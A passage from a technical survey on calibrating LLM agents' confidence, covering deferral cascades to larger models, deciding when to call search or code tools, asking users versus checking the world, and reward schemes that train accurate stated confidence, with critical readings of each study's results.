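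A test on *ClashEval*, with hypotheses fixed beforehand, went less well. Because the test used every altered copy, 89% of its documents were wrong. With Llama, the system scored −29.1, 12 points better than CK-PLUG but far worse than the zero it would have scored by always abstaining. A method that ignored the document and abstained on 62% of questions scored −9.5. The selector was trained on Wikidata facts and was badly calibrated on ordinary passages. Answers that it gave an average 49% chance of being right were right 18% of the time. The researchers had also set π at 25%, although only 11% of the documents were right.

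The system depends on the model having useful knowledge. On a set of yes-or-no questions about housing law, which Qwen got wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. The system also needs someone to supply π. Developers could estimate it by checking a sample of retrieved documents, but if they used one value for a whole search tool, a museum's own site and an old forum post would get the same π. Separate estimates for each type of site would be more useful but would require checking more documents.

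Pham Van and Tran also favor showing both answers to the user. The agent could report that the museum's page lists 22 euros and that the price from the model's memory is 18, and say how sure it is of each. The user can then check the date on the page or call the museum. Their experiments score only the system's final answer, so they don't show whether people decide better when they see both. An agent buying the ticket itself still has to choose one price.

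## Deciding whether to consult a larger model or a tool

So far, the agent has had all the candidate answers. Often it has only its own and must decide whether a second one is worth the time or money. In the museum example, the agent has "18 euros" from memory. A web search would take a few seconds, and a call to the larger model costs money. The agent can score only the answer it has, so it must predict how much the other source would help.

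### The confidence cascade

Deferral means passing a question to another source instead of using the answer at hand. A cascade is a series of models tried in order, usually cheapest first, with a deferral rule between each model and the next. In the simplest kind, the rule looks only at the confidence of the model that has just answered:

1. The cheapest model answers the question and gets a confidence score.
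2. If the score is above that model's threshold, the system uses the answer and stops.
3. Otherwise the next model answers, and the system compares its score with a threshold of its own.
4. If the question reaches the last model, the system uses that model's answer whatever its score.

Suppose a call to the small model costs 1 cent, a call to the large one costs 20 cents, and 30% of questions fall below the threshold. The average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 cents per question, about a third of the cost of always using the large model. Each deferred question costs 21 cents because it requires both calls, but the cascade is cheaper overall as long as it defers fewer than 95% of questions.

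Deferring to a larger model resembles selective prediction with the larger model in place of "I don't know", except that the penalty for abstaining is the same on every question, while the benefit of deferring depends on whether the larger model can answer the question.

### When deferral pays

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best possible rule for two models. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two models' chances of being right on a given question, and let c be the cost of calling the second model, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. Using the first model's answer costs 1 − p₁ on average. Deferring costs 1 − p₂ for the second model's possible error, plus c for the call. Deferring is therefore cheaper when 1 − p₂ + c < 1 − p₁, which is to say when

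p₂ − p₁ > c.

The agent should defer if the second model's chance of being right, p₂, exceeds the first's, p₁, by more than the cost of the call, c. The cost of running the first model doesn't affect the decision because the agent has already run it. If a developer limits the share of questions the agent may defer, rather than setting c directly, the same rule applies with the value of c that uses up that share. A wrong decision loses the difference between p₂ − p₁ and c, so mistakes on borderline questions do little harm.

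Chow's rule is the special case in which the second source is always right (p₂ = 1). The condition then becomes p₁ < 1 − c, with c in place of the abstention cost d. A developer who sends everything below Chow's threshold to a larger model therefore assumes that model is always right.

The derivation assumes that the second answer replaces the first. An agent that keeps both and compares them can sometimes return to the first when the second is worse, so consulting may be worth more than p₂ − p₁, provided its scores for the two answers are comparable.

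### When the first model's confidence is enough

A confidence cascade uses an estimate of p₁, the first model's chance of being right, and ignores p₂, the second model's chance. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that if ranking the questions by p₁ gives the same order as ranking them by p₁ − p₂, then thresholding the true p₁ is as good as the optimal rule at every deferral rate.

The two orders match if the second model is equally accurate on every question, because the gain from deferring, p₂ − p₁, then depends only on p₁. They also match if the second model's accuracy falls on the same questions as the first's, but more slowly. For instance, if p₂ = 0.6 + 0.4p₁, the gain is 0.6 − 0.6p₁, which is largest where the first model is least accurate. Many pairs of small and large general-purpose models probably behave roughly like this, which would help explain why confidence cascades often work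 well.

The next example breaks the condition.

| Question | First model's chance | Second model's chance | Change from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 | +0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

As a developer raises the threshold, the cascade defers question 2 first, because the first model is less confident on it. A threshold between 0.30 and 0.55 defers only question 2, and a threshold above 0.55 defers both. No threshold defers only question 1, although that is the best choice.

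| Questions deferred | Expected right answers | After a cost of 0.1 per call |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Question 2 only | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Both | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Question 1 only | 1.25 | 1.15 |

When the budget covers only one call, the confidence cascade does worse than never deferring. Recalibration can't fix this, because the first model's scores are already perfectly calibrated and the cascade lacks information about the second model.

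Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which this is likely to happen, and tested each with image classifiers.

A confidence cascade, which consults a larger model whenever a small one is unsure, can be less accurate than a rule that uses both models' confidence when the larger model is a specialist. One experiment paired a small general classifier with a larger one trained on all the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, but only a small fraction of the other pictures. The cascade sent the larger model every picture that the small one found difficult, including many that weren't of dogs. A rule that used both models' confidence was clearly more accurate when the larger model had trained on only 2% or 4% of the non-dog pictures. When it had trained on all of them, the two rules did about equally well. Most tools are also specialists. A calculator, for example,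 is nearly always right about sums but can't help with ticket prices.

Noisy labels also make a cascade consult the second model needlessly. If the recorded answers to some questions are random, neither model can predict them, but the first model's low confidence still sends those questions to the second. To test this, the researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories. An agent would face a similar problem with a question too vague to have a definite answer.

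Under distribution shift, the inputs in use differ from those in training, and this may affect the two models differently. In this test, both models were trained on many examples of some categories and few of others, then tested on all categories equally often. The larger model did better on the rare categories, but the small model's confidence was a poor guide to which pictures belonged to them.

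### Learning to estimate the difference

A rule that needs the second model's confidence defeats the purpose of a cascade, since the agent would have to call that model every time. Jitkrittum and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the gain from deferring:

1. Run both models on labelled examples set aside for the purpose.
2. Give each example a value of +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.
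3. Train the network to predict this value from the first model's output.
4. In use, run the first model and the network, and defer when the prediction is greater than c.

A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average target value among examples it represents similarly, which here is p₂ − p₁. Suppose the labelled set contains 100 questions like question 1. Only the second model is right on 43 of them, only the first on 3, both on 52 and neither on 2. The average is (43 − 3)/100, or 0.40. Among 100 questions like question 2, only the second model might be right on 8 and only the first on 18, for an average of −0.10. With c = 0.1, the agent would defer question 1 and keep question 2.

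The network's input is the first model's probability for every category, not just the highest one. Two pictures may both have a top probability of 0.4, with the rest spread over dog breeds for one and over furniture for the other. The network can learn to defer only the first. A language agent has no fixed list of categories, so its developer would need other inputs, such as the question's topic.

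In all three situations, learned rules were more accurate than the confidence cascade over much of the range of deferral rates. They improved little on it where the second model was a good generalist. If nothing in the first model's output predicts the second model's mistakes, the best available estimate of p₂ is a constant, and the learned rule becomes equivalent to a confidence threshold.

Learned rules can also overfit. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict. Although the network had only two small hidden layers, it fitted its training examples much better than the test pictures. Like the joint models discussed earlier, this method needs labelled questions that both sources have answered. The experiments cover only images, but the optimal rule and the lemma hold for any pair of sources.

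### Calling a tool only when unsure

*Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2024) describes UALA, a confidence cascade whose second stage is a tool. The agent first answers from memory. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches Wikipedia or Google and answers again. If the new answer is also too uncertain, the agent can ask a person.

To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the model's uncertainty on training questions it answered correctly from memory. In the main version for open-ended questions, 90% of these uncertainty values fall below the threshold. The method therefore sends the tool about a tenth of the questions the model would have answered correctly by itself. It doesn't account for how often the tool is right or what it costs.

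The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-3.5, with the total number of tool calls in parentheses. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test. ReAct, the standard baseline, has the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls on every question. Both versions of UALA use the model's answer from memory if the search doesn't produce an answer.

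| Method | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory | 34.8 (0) | 57.6 (0) | 69.0 (0) |
| Majority vote over nine samples from memory | 39.4 (0) | 58.5 (0) | 70.0 (0) |
| ReAct | 32.0 (2,114) | 55.5 (709) | 55.8 (1,824) |
| UALA, token probabilities | 39.2 (403) | 66.4 (134) | 71.4 (662) |
| UALA, agreement among samples | 41.3 (1,183) | 66.9 (234) | 72.2 (641) |

The model became less accurate on all three tests when it used tools on every question. UALA, which uses tools only on uncertain questions, was more accurate than answering from memory alone, so the tools did help on the questions it selected. But much of UALA's lead over ReAct comes from not using tools where they would have reduced accuracy. On HotpotQA, the version of UALA that uses less compute did no better than a majority vote with no tools.

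The uncertainty formula that Han and colleagues used on HotpotQA also has a problem. As the paper describes it, the agent divides each answer token's probability by the sum over all the answer's tokens, then computes the entropy of the results. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 each become 0.5 and 0.5, and so do two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 each, so both answers get an uncertainty of 0.69. The score measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the tokens, and tends to rise with the number of tokens. It may still work to some extent if longer answers are more often wrong.

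Verbalized confidence worked less well. Raising its threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the number of tool calls on HotpotQA from 97 to 1,109 and lowered accuracy from 37.2% to 34.4%. A large group of answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or just below would explain the jump in calls. Han and colleagues attribute it to the many answers above 0.9, but those wouldn't trigger a call.

In *SMARTCAL*, Shen, Zhu and Chen (2024) studied unnecessary tool use and found that GPT and Llama 3 models misused at least one tool in over 20% of their reasoning steps on questions about little-known people and things. The models were also overconfident in their choice of tools. More than 90% of their stated confidence scores fell in ranges where confidence exceeded the accuracy of the answers.

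In their method, a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, first judges whether the agent's model probably knows the answer already and which tools look useful, then writes the agent an instruction based on that judgment. The researchers also run the agent on a separate set of questions and record how often it is right at each level of stated confidence. The agent then answers following the instruction, and another model uses that record to correct the agent's stated confidence.

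On one of the tested agent frameworks, average accuracy over three datasets and three models rose from 45.4% to 53.0%. GPT-4's accuracy on one dataset rose from 44.8% to 63.5% as it stopped using various tools that mostly returned nothing useful.

In the one test that separated the parts, using only the confidence record left accuracy identical to the baseline for all three models, though it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). Using only the instruction raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points. The gain therefore came from the stronger model's advice about when to use tools, not from a threshold on the agent's own confidence. For the weaker models, some of the gain may reflect help from GPT-4 Turbo.

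These models are several generations old, and newer ones may choose tools better. Zhang and colleagues point out that most such methods determine whether to call a tool but not what to do if its output is wrong.

### Putting a price on the call

UALA calls a tool at the same level of uncertainty whether the call is nearly free or very expensive. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested agents that know the price. A right answer earns 1 point without a search and γ points with one, where γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If the agent is right with probability p₁ from memory and p₂ after a search, it should search when

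γ · p₂ ≥ p₁.

This is the earlier rule with c = (1 − γ)p₂, apart from ties. Ding and colleagues use the same value of p₂ for every question, so the first source's confidence is enough to make the decision. The threshold still depends on γ. If searching gives 58% accuracy, the agent should search when its confidence is below 0.29 at γ = 0.5, but only when it is below 0.12 at γ = 0.2.

In the experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts, and its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.618. It was right only 22.6% of the time from memory, so if it was nearly always overconfident, its average stated confidence must have been around 84%. An agent that put these confidence values into the formula would almost never search, even at the lowest price in the experiment. Isotonic regression on labelled questions reduced the ECE to 0.029.

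The researchers then put the recalibrated estimate into the prompt and left the decision to the model. They drew γ at random between 0.1 and 0.65 for each question.

| Method | Share of questions searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, no written reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with written reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
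| Same, with its recalibrated confidence in the prompt | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The most accurate method scored lower than the two that searched selectively because it searched on nearly every question and lost points for each search. Ignoring confidence and searching whenever γ is above 0.39, the break-even point for the average question, would score about 0.26. Judging questions individually adds roughly 0.03 points to that. The recalibrated estimate accounts for 0.01 of the improvement, a small gain for a test of this size.

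A few lines of code could apply the inequality without any reasoning from the model, but the main results don't include such a program. Letting the model decide makes more sense when the best plan is harder to write down. In a test of this ability, the model had to guess which of three boxes held a prize, and each look inside a box reduced the prize's value. The best policy is to guess as soon as one box's probability exceeds the discount. Given the probabilities, Qwen3-8B followed this policy in 94% of cases when it could reason in writing and in 20% when it couldn't.

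In another task, an agent had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or run its code and risk failure. Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one agent on a reward that was discounted for tests and code runs. This agent always ran at least one test before its first attempt, however much a test reduced the reward compared with running the code. A second agent, trained the same way, also received probabilities for each format, estimated from the file's name. It varied its approach with the discounts and earned an average reward of 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first.

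### Deferring single actions to a larger model

Many agents take a long series of actions, only some of which are difficult. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model writes its reasoning and proposes an action at each step. If the uncertainty of the proposed action is above a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model resumes at the next step.

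Uncertainty can be computed from the tokens of the reasoning or of the action. ReDAct compares the two on 2,411 steps by Qwen3-80B in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with GPT-5.2 judging whether each step was sensible. Mean token entropy had an AUROC of 0.71 when computed on the action and 0.60 on the reasoning, so ReDAct uses only the action. The result fits the earlier finding that scores work better on a short answer than on all the text around it.

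Setting the threshold requires no labels. The researchers run the small model alone on 100 practice episodes and choose the value that would have produced an average of five calls to the larger model per episode. In real use, those calls affect later steps and their scores, but the actual number of calls stayed close to the target.

The table shows the results on 400 ALFWorld episodes. The best score was the action's average negative log-probability per token. The cost of using GPT-5.2 alone is an estimate based on the study's total spending.

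| Method | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| With GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| With GPT-5.2 at uncertain steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | about $45 |

The agent matched GPT-5.2's success rate for a little over a third of the cost by calling it on about 15% of steps. Most of the improvement didn't depend on uncertainty, since calling GPT-5.2 at random steps gained 8.7 percentage points and choosing the uncertain steps added 3.8 more. The success rates for random and uncertainty-based calls have standard errors of 2.6 and 1.1 points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based calls also did better than random ones with several other pairs of models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

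In MiniGrid, a simple grid world with a key and a locked door, the small model alone succeeded in 85.5% of episodes. Calling GPT-5.2 at random raised this to 93.0%, and calling it at uncertain steps raised it to 95.0%. In this environment, neither combination matched GPT-5.2 alone, which reached 99.0%.

Like any confidence cascade, ReDAct calls the larger model when the small one is uncertain, without estimating how much the call will help. In ALFWorld, these calls came mostly late in an episode, when the small model had already gone wrong and was growing more uncertain. Late calls cost more because the prompt includes the whole history, so choosing uncertain steps was more expensive than choosing random ones. Late calls may also help less, if the larger model can no longer recover from the earlier mistakes. A rule trained to predict the gain from each call might intervene earlier, but the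 study didn't test one.

### Choosing whom to ask

When the agent already had all the answers, the best choice was the source with the largest chance of being right, p_k. If consulting source k costs c_k and the agent can consult only one, it should instead choose the source with the largest net value, p_k − c_k, counting its own answer as a source with no further cost. Suppose the museum agent's own answer has a 55% chance of being right. The larger model has a 60% chance at a cost of 0.10, and a web search has an 85% chance at a cost of 0.05. The net values are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.80, so the agent should search the web.

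The best source also depends on what information is missing. No search can reveal which day the user wants to visit, and the user probably doesn't know whether tickets are sold out. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presents PROUR, a router for this choice that separates doubt about what the user wants from doubt about the outside world.

At each step, a language model proposes several interpretations of the user's goal. For each interpretation k, it estimates a probability distribution p_k over the agent's next action. (Here p_k is a whole distribution, not one source's chance of being right.) If p̄ is the average of these distributions and H is entropy, then

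doubt about the user's wish = H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)

doubt about the world = average of H(p_k)

The first quantity is high when different interpretations lead to different actions. The second is high when the choice of action would remain uncertain even if the correct interpretation were known. Their sum is the total uncertainty H(p̄).

Suppose a user asks for a museum ticket "this weekend", and the agent considers two interpretations, Saturday and Sunday. Under each, it knows which ticket to buy. The average distribution is split evenly between two actions, so its entropy is 0.69, while the entropy within each interpretation is zero. All the uncertainty is about what the user wants, so the agent should ask which day they meant. Now suppose the user has said Saturday, but the agent can't tell whether the museum requires a timed ticket. Every interpretation of the request gives the same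 even split between two kinds of ticket. The entropy is still 0.69, but all of it comes from uncertainty about the world, so the agent should check the museum's booking system.

If the first quantity is above 0.25, PROUR asks the user a question. If not, and the second is above 0.20, it checks with read-only tools. Otherwise, it acts. It considers asking the user before using tools because what to look up may depend on what the user wants. Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using 240 labelled steps. A separate small model writes the questions. Li and colleagues trained it by rewarding questions whose answers made the user's true goal, or the correct next action, more probable.

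The system was tested on τ-bench, in which an agent handles retail and airline requests from a simulated customer. The main tests used Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Method | Retail | Airline | Average success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Only asks the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Only checks the world | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| A prompted model chooses between them | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
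| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

Having both options helped on average, although checking the world alone did slightly better on the airline tasks. The fairest test of the entropy formulas compares PROUR with a prompted model that makes the same choice without them. PROUR leads by 2.4 points on average, mostly because it succeeded on about four more of the 115 retail tasks. PROUR also had the higher average on a newer benchmark that adds a telecom domain, 29.0% to 26.3%.

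The step counts don't include the computation used to estimate uncertainty, and each estimate requires five interpretations and a set of sampled actions. When Li and colleagues limited the number of estimates per episode, the average success rate rose from 18.4% at the smallest limit to 29.4% at a limit of 16. Higher limits used more computation and slightly lowered the success rate.

PROUR's thresholds don't account for how much a question bothers the user or whether the chosen source is likely to have the answer. Li and colleagues found that 89% of the missing information in τ-bench lay in the outside world and 11% with the user, so an agent that asks the user about everything it doubts will usually be asking the wrong source. Real users might also lose patience with such questions, though simulated users never do.

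## How tools change an agent's confidence, and training to correct it

When an agent calls a tool, the output becomes part of the prompt and affects every score the agent computes afterwards. *ClashEval* showed that a model can give a high token probability to an answer it copied from a wrong document. Suppose museum pages list the right price 70% of the time and the model copies prices correctly 98% of the time. The score would be about 0.98, but only about 69% of the answers would be right.

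A tool can raise or lower a model's verbalized confidence, and the direction seems to depend on the kind of tool. A model could allow for the chance that a page the tool returns is wrong when it states its confidence, but these shifts mean it may not do so reliably.

### Search and code interpreters

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, answering from memory, with a tool it was prompted to use, and with the tool after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful outputs. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, for competition mathematics. The researchers call search an evidence tool because it supplies information that may be wrong or irrelevant, and the interpreter a verification tool because it returns an exact result or an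 error message.

To compare confidence on the same questions, they looked only at those the model got wrong in all three settings. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on those questions, with its accuracy on all questions in parentheses.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
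| HotpotQA | search | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident. The differences between using no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. But even the lowest average confidence in wrong answers was 0.868, so the model remained very overconfident with the code interpreter.

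Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. A faulty program often crashes, which gives the model evidence of an error. A search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat the search itself, or a passage that repeats words from the question, as support for its answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The search questions were all factual and the code questions all mathematical, so the kind of question may explain part of the difference. A cleaner test would give the model both tools on the same questions.

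The figures also cover only one model, with 3 billion parameters, and leave out the questions it got right. Calibration over all answers can improve even as confidence in wrong answers rises, if the tool makes enough more answers right. If the model was about as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, subtracting its accuracy from the confidence in the table gives a rough estimate of the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. On Natural Questions, the estimate is 0.72 without a tool and 0.52 with trained search. The second figure is close to the ECE of 0.528 that the paper reports for the same agent. The overall gap probably shrank with search because the model was right almost three times as often. On HotpotQA, the estimate hardly changed, at 0.67 without search and 0.69 with it.

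Prompted code use had the reverse effect. On MATH-500, confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.971 to 0.913, but accuracy fell from 63.4% to 48.6%, so the estimated gap between the two grew from 0.34 to 0.43. The paper's claim that search worsens calibration and code improves it is therefore too broad. The experiment does show that confidence in a wrong answer depends on the tool that produced it.

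This matters when an agent compares answers from different tools. Suppose a user asks what a museum visit costs for two adults and three children. The agent finds a total of 70 euros on a travel blog and states a confidence of 0.95. It also downloads the museum's price list, adds up the tickets with a short program, gets 59 euros and states a confidence of 0.89. These two scores are roughly the average confidences in the table that the trained agents gave to wrong answers on Natural Questions and MATH-500. An agent that picks the answer with the higher score would choose the blog's total, although the 0.06 difference may come entirely from the choice of tool.

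The agent's developers should therefore record which tool produced each answer and recalibrate the scores for each tool separately, as they would for different models. They can't just subtract 0.06 from every search score, because the figures come from different questions and two separately trained agents.

### Confidence on GAIA

Zhao and colleagues measured calibration on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools. They converted average token entropy H into a confidence score, 1/(1 + H). Across six open models of at most 14 billion parameters, the average ECE was 0.790, compared with 0.391 on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge without tools. ECE on GAIA varied little between models, from 0.745 for the largest, Qwen3-14B, to 0.836 for Llama 3.2 3B.

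The paper also counts an answer as confidently wrong if it was wrong and its entropy was below the median. These made up 40.77% of the answers on GAIA, compared with 14.95% on the other benchmarks. Because only half of all answers can fall below the median, about 82% of the low-entropy answers on GAIA were wrong, not nearly half as the paper states. Even for Qwen3-8B, which had the lowest rate, the figure was about 73%.

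Tools don't account for the whole increase in ECE. The formula 1/(1 + H) does not produce a probability, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and their scores are not comparable across models with different vocabularies. The questions are also very hard for these models. Scores were too high by 0.79 on average, and because a score can't exceed 1, accuracy must have been 21% or less. Even without tools, average ECE rose with difficulty, from 0.110 on school mathematics to 0.632 on AIME 2025.

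The researchers' causal analysis gives some reason to think that tools play a part. It identified the success of first-round tool calls, rather than entropy, as the most consistent direct cause of right answers. A model may write fluently, with low entropy, after a search fails to find the necessary page. Its token probabilities then contain little information about the main cause of the error.

### Adding the tool's own uncertainty

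Some tools provide an uncertainty estimate with their output. A classifier, for example, gives a probability for each category. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy (2025), in *Tools in the Loop*, combine the tool's uncertainty with the model's. The model reads a question x, writes a tool call a, receives the output z and gives an answer y. The entropy of the final answer is then

H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − H(a | x, y) − H(z | y, a)

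The three positive terms measure uncertainty about how to call the tool, about its output, and about the answer once the output is known. The two negative terms subtract uncertainty that doesn't affect the answer. They are hard to compute because they require working backwards from an answer to all the calls and outputs that could have led to it.

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy drop the first term and the two negative ones by making two assumptions. The answer must depend so closely on the tool's output that each almost determines the other, and the question must contain everything needed to write the call. This leaves

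combined uncertainty = H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

For H(y | z, x), they use either the entropy of the answer's wording or its semantic entropy, and semantic entropy works better in most of their tests. Suppose a classifier gives two flower species a probability of 0.5 each, and the model then repeats the species it received with an entropy of 0.05. The combined uncertainty is 0.74, even though the model's own entropy is very low. If the classifier had given one species 0.95, the combined uncertainty would be 0.25.

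The researchers tested this on questions built from two standard classification datasets, on irises and diabetes, and on yes-or-no questions with retrieved documents. The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Semantic entropy of the answer | Entropy of the tool | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irises | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
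| Diabetes | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Retrieved documents | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain comes from including the tool's entropy, which beats the model's own entropy on all three sets of questions. However, the experiment made this easier than usual because its simulated classifiers chose a category at random in half the cases and gave a high probability to the right one in the other half. High entropy therefore reliably marked the cases where the tool was guessing. A real classifier can be confidently wrong, and the combined score would then be low despite the error.

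Retrieval fits the assumptions less well. The method turns the similarity between the question and each document into a probability, and treats an even spread over documents as a sign of doubt. But suppose five equally relevant pages all list a price of 22 euros. The retrieval entropy is 1.61, although it doesn't matter which page the agent reads. The term H(z | y, a) in the full formula would cancel this entropy, but the short version leaves that term out. This omission may help explain the smaller gain on retrieved documents. Many tools don't report probabilities, so a developer would have to estimate their reliability from past results.

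*Uncertainty Calibration for Tool-Using Language Agents* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) takes that more general approach. Its method, ProbeCal, adjusts the agent's internal probabilities to match how effective the tool is. The agent then uses these probabilities to choose among prompts and among execution paths, which are alternative ways of carrying out a task with tools. Liu, Dou and colleagues report consistent improvements over unadjusted models. A combined entropy also needs this kind of adjustment before the agent can compare it with another source's score.

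### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train the model to state its confidence more accurately. Reinforcement learning for question answering usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model gets no reward for reporting doubt.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract a penalty for the error in q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

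reward = c − (q − c)²

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. To see what the model should state, suppose its answer has a chance p of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the model's average reward is highest when it states q = p. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40.

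Substituting q = p gives an expected reward of p², which rises with p, so the model also earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty that favors stating the true probability has this property. With a logarithmic penalty, the expected reward for stating p is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model would earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, for a reward of exactly 0.

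Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer it. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
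| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, scored by a separate trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The improvement in AUROC matters more for choosing among answers, since recalibration can lower ECE but can't improve a ranking. Still, average token probability from the model trained on correctness alone ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the trained confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.72. The trained confidence ranked answers better on the other datasets, where token probability reached an AUROC of only 0.60.

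The prompt also told the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number. When the researchers removed that step, ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the step to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large. When the model gave different answers to the same question in repeated samples, its average confidences in those answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but more than 1 on other datasets. Even after training, selecting the sample with the highest stated confidence worked less well than a majority vote weighted by confidence.

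### A margin between right and wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues applied the same reward to search agents. They trained three small Qwen models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions and on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions not used in training.

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
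|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Minus the squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Minus one-third of the squared error | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The full penalty produced by far the best ECE and AUROC, but accuracy on Natural Questions fell by almost half. Damani and colleagues had seen no such drop, and they proved that a better answer always gets a higher reward on average. But on hard questions, the difference may be too small for the model to learn from. An answer with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.01, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero gets 0.

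The published numbers for Natural Questions, including a Brier score of 0.091, closely fit an agent that states only 0% or 100% confidence. It would state 100% on about 31% of the questions and be right on 71% of those. It would answer the rest wrongly with 0% confidence, which amounts to abstaining. Such an agent is more useful than its accuracy suggests, but it gives up on many questions that it could have answered.

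Xuan and colleagues propose a margin-separated reward to prevent this. It gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0:

reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ can be any positive numbers. Whether the reward makes honesty the best policy depends on them. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the part of the expected reward that depends on q is

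−pβ₁(1 − q)² − (1 − p)β₂q²

Its slope is 2pβ₁(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)β₂q. Setting this to zero gives the confidence that earns the most:

q = pβ₁ / (pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂)

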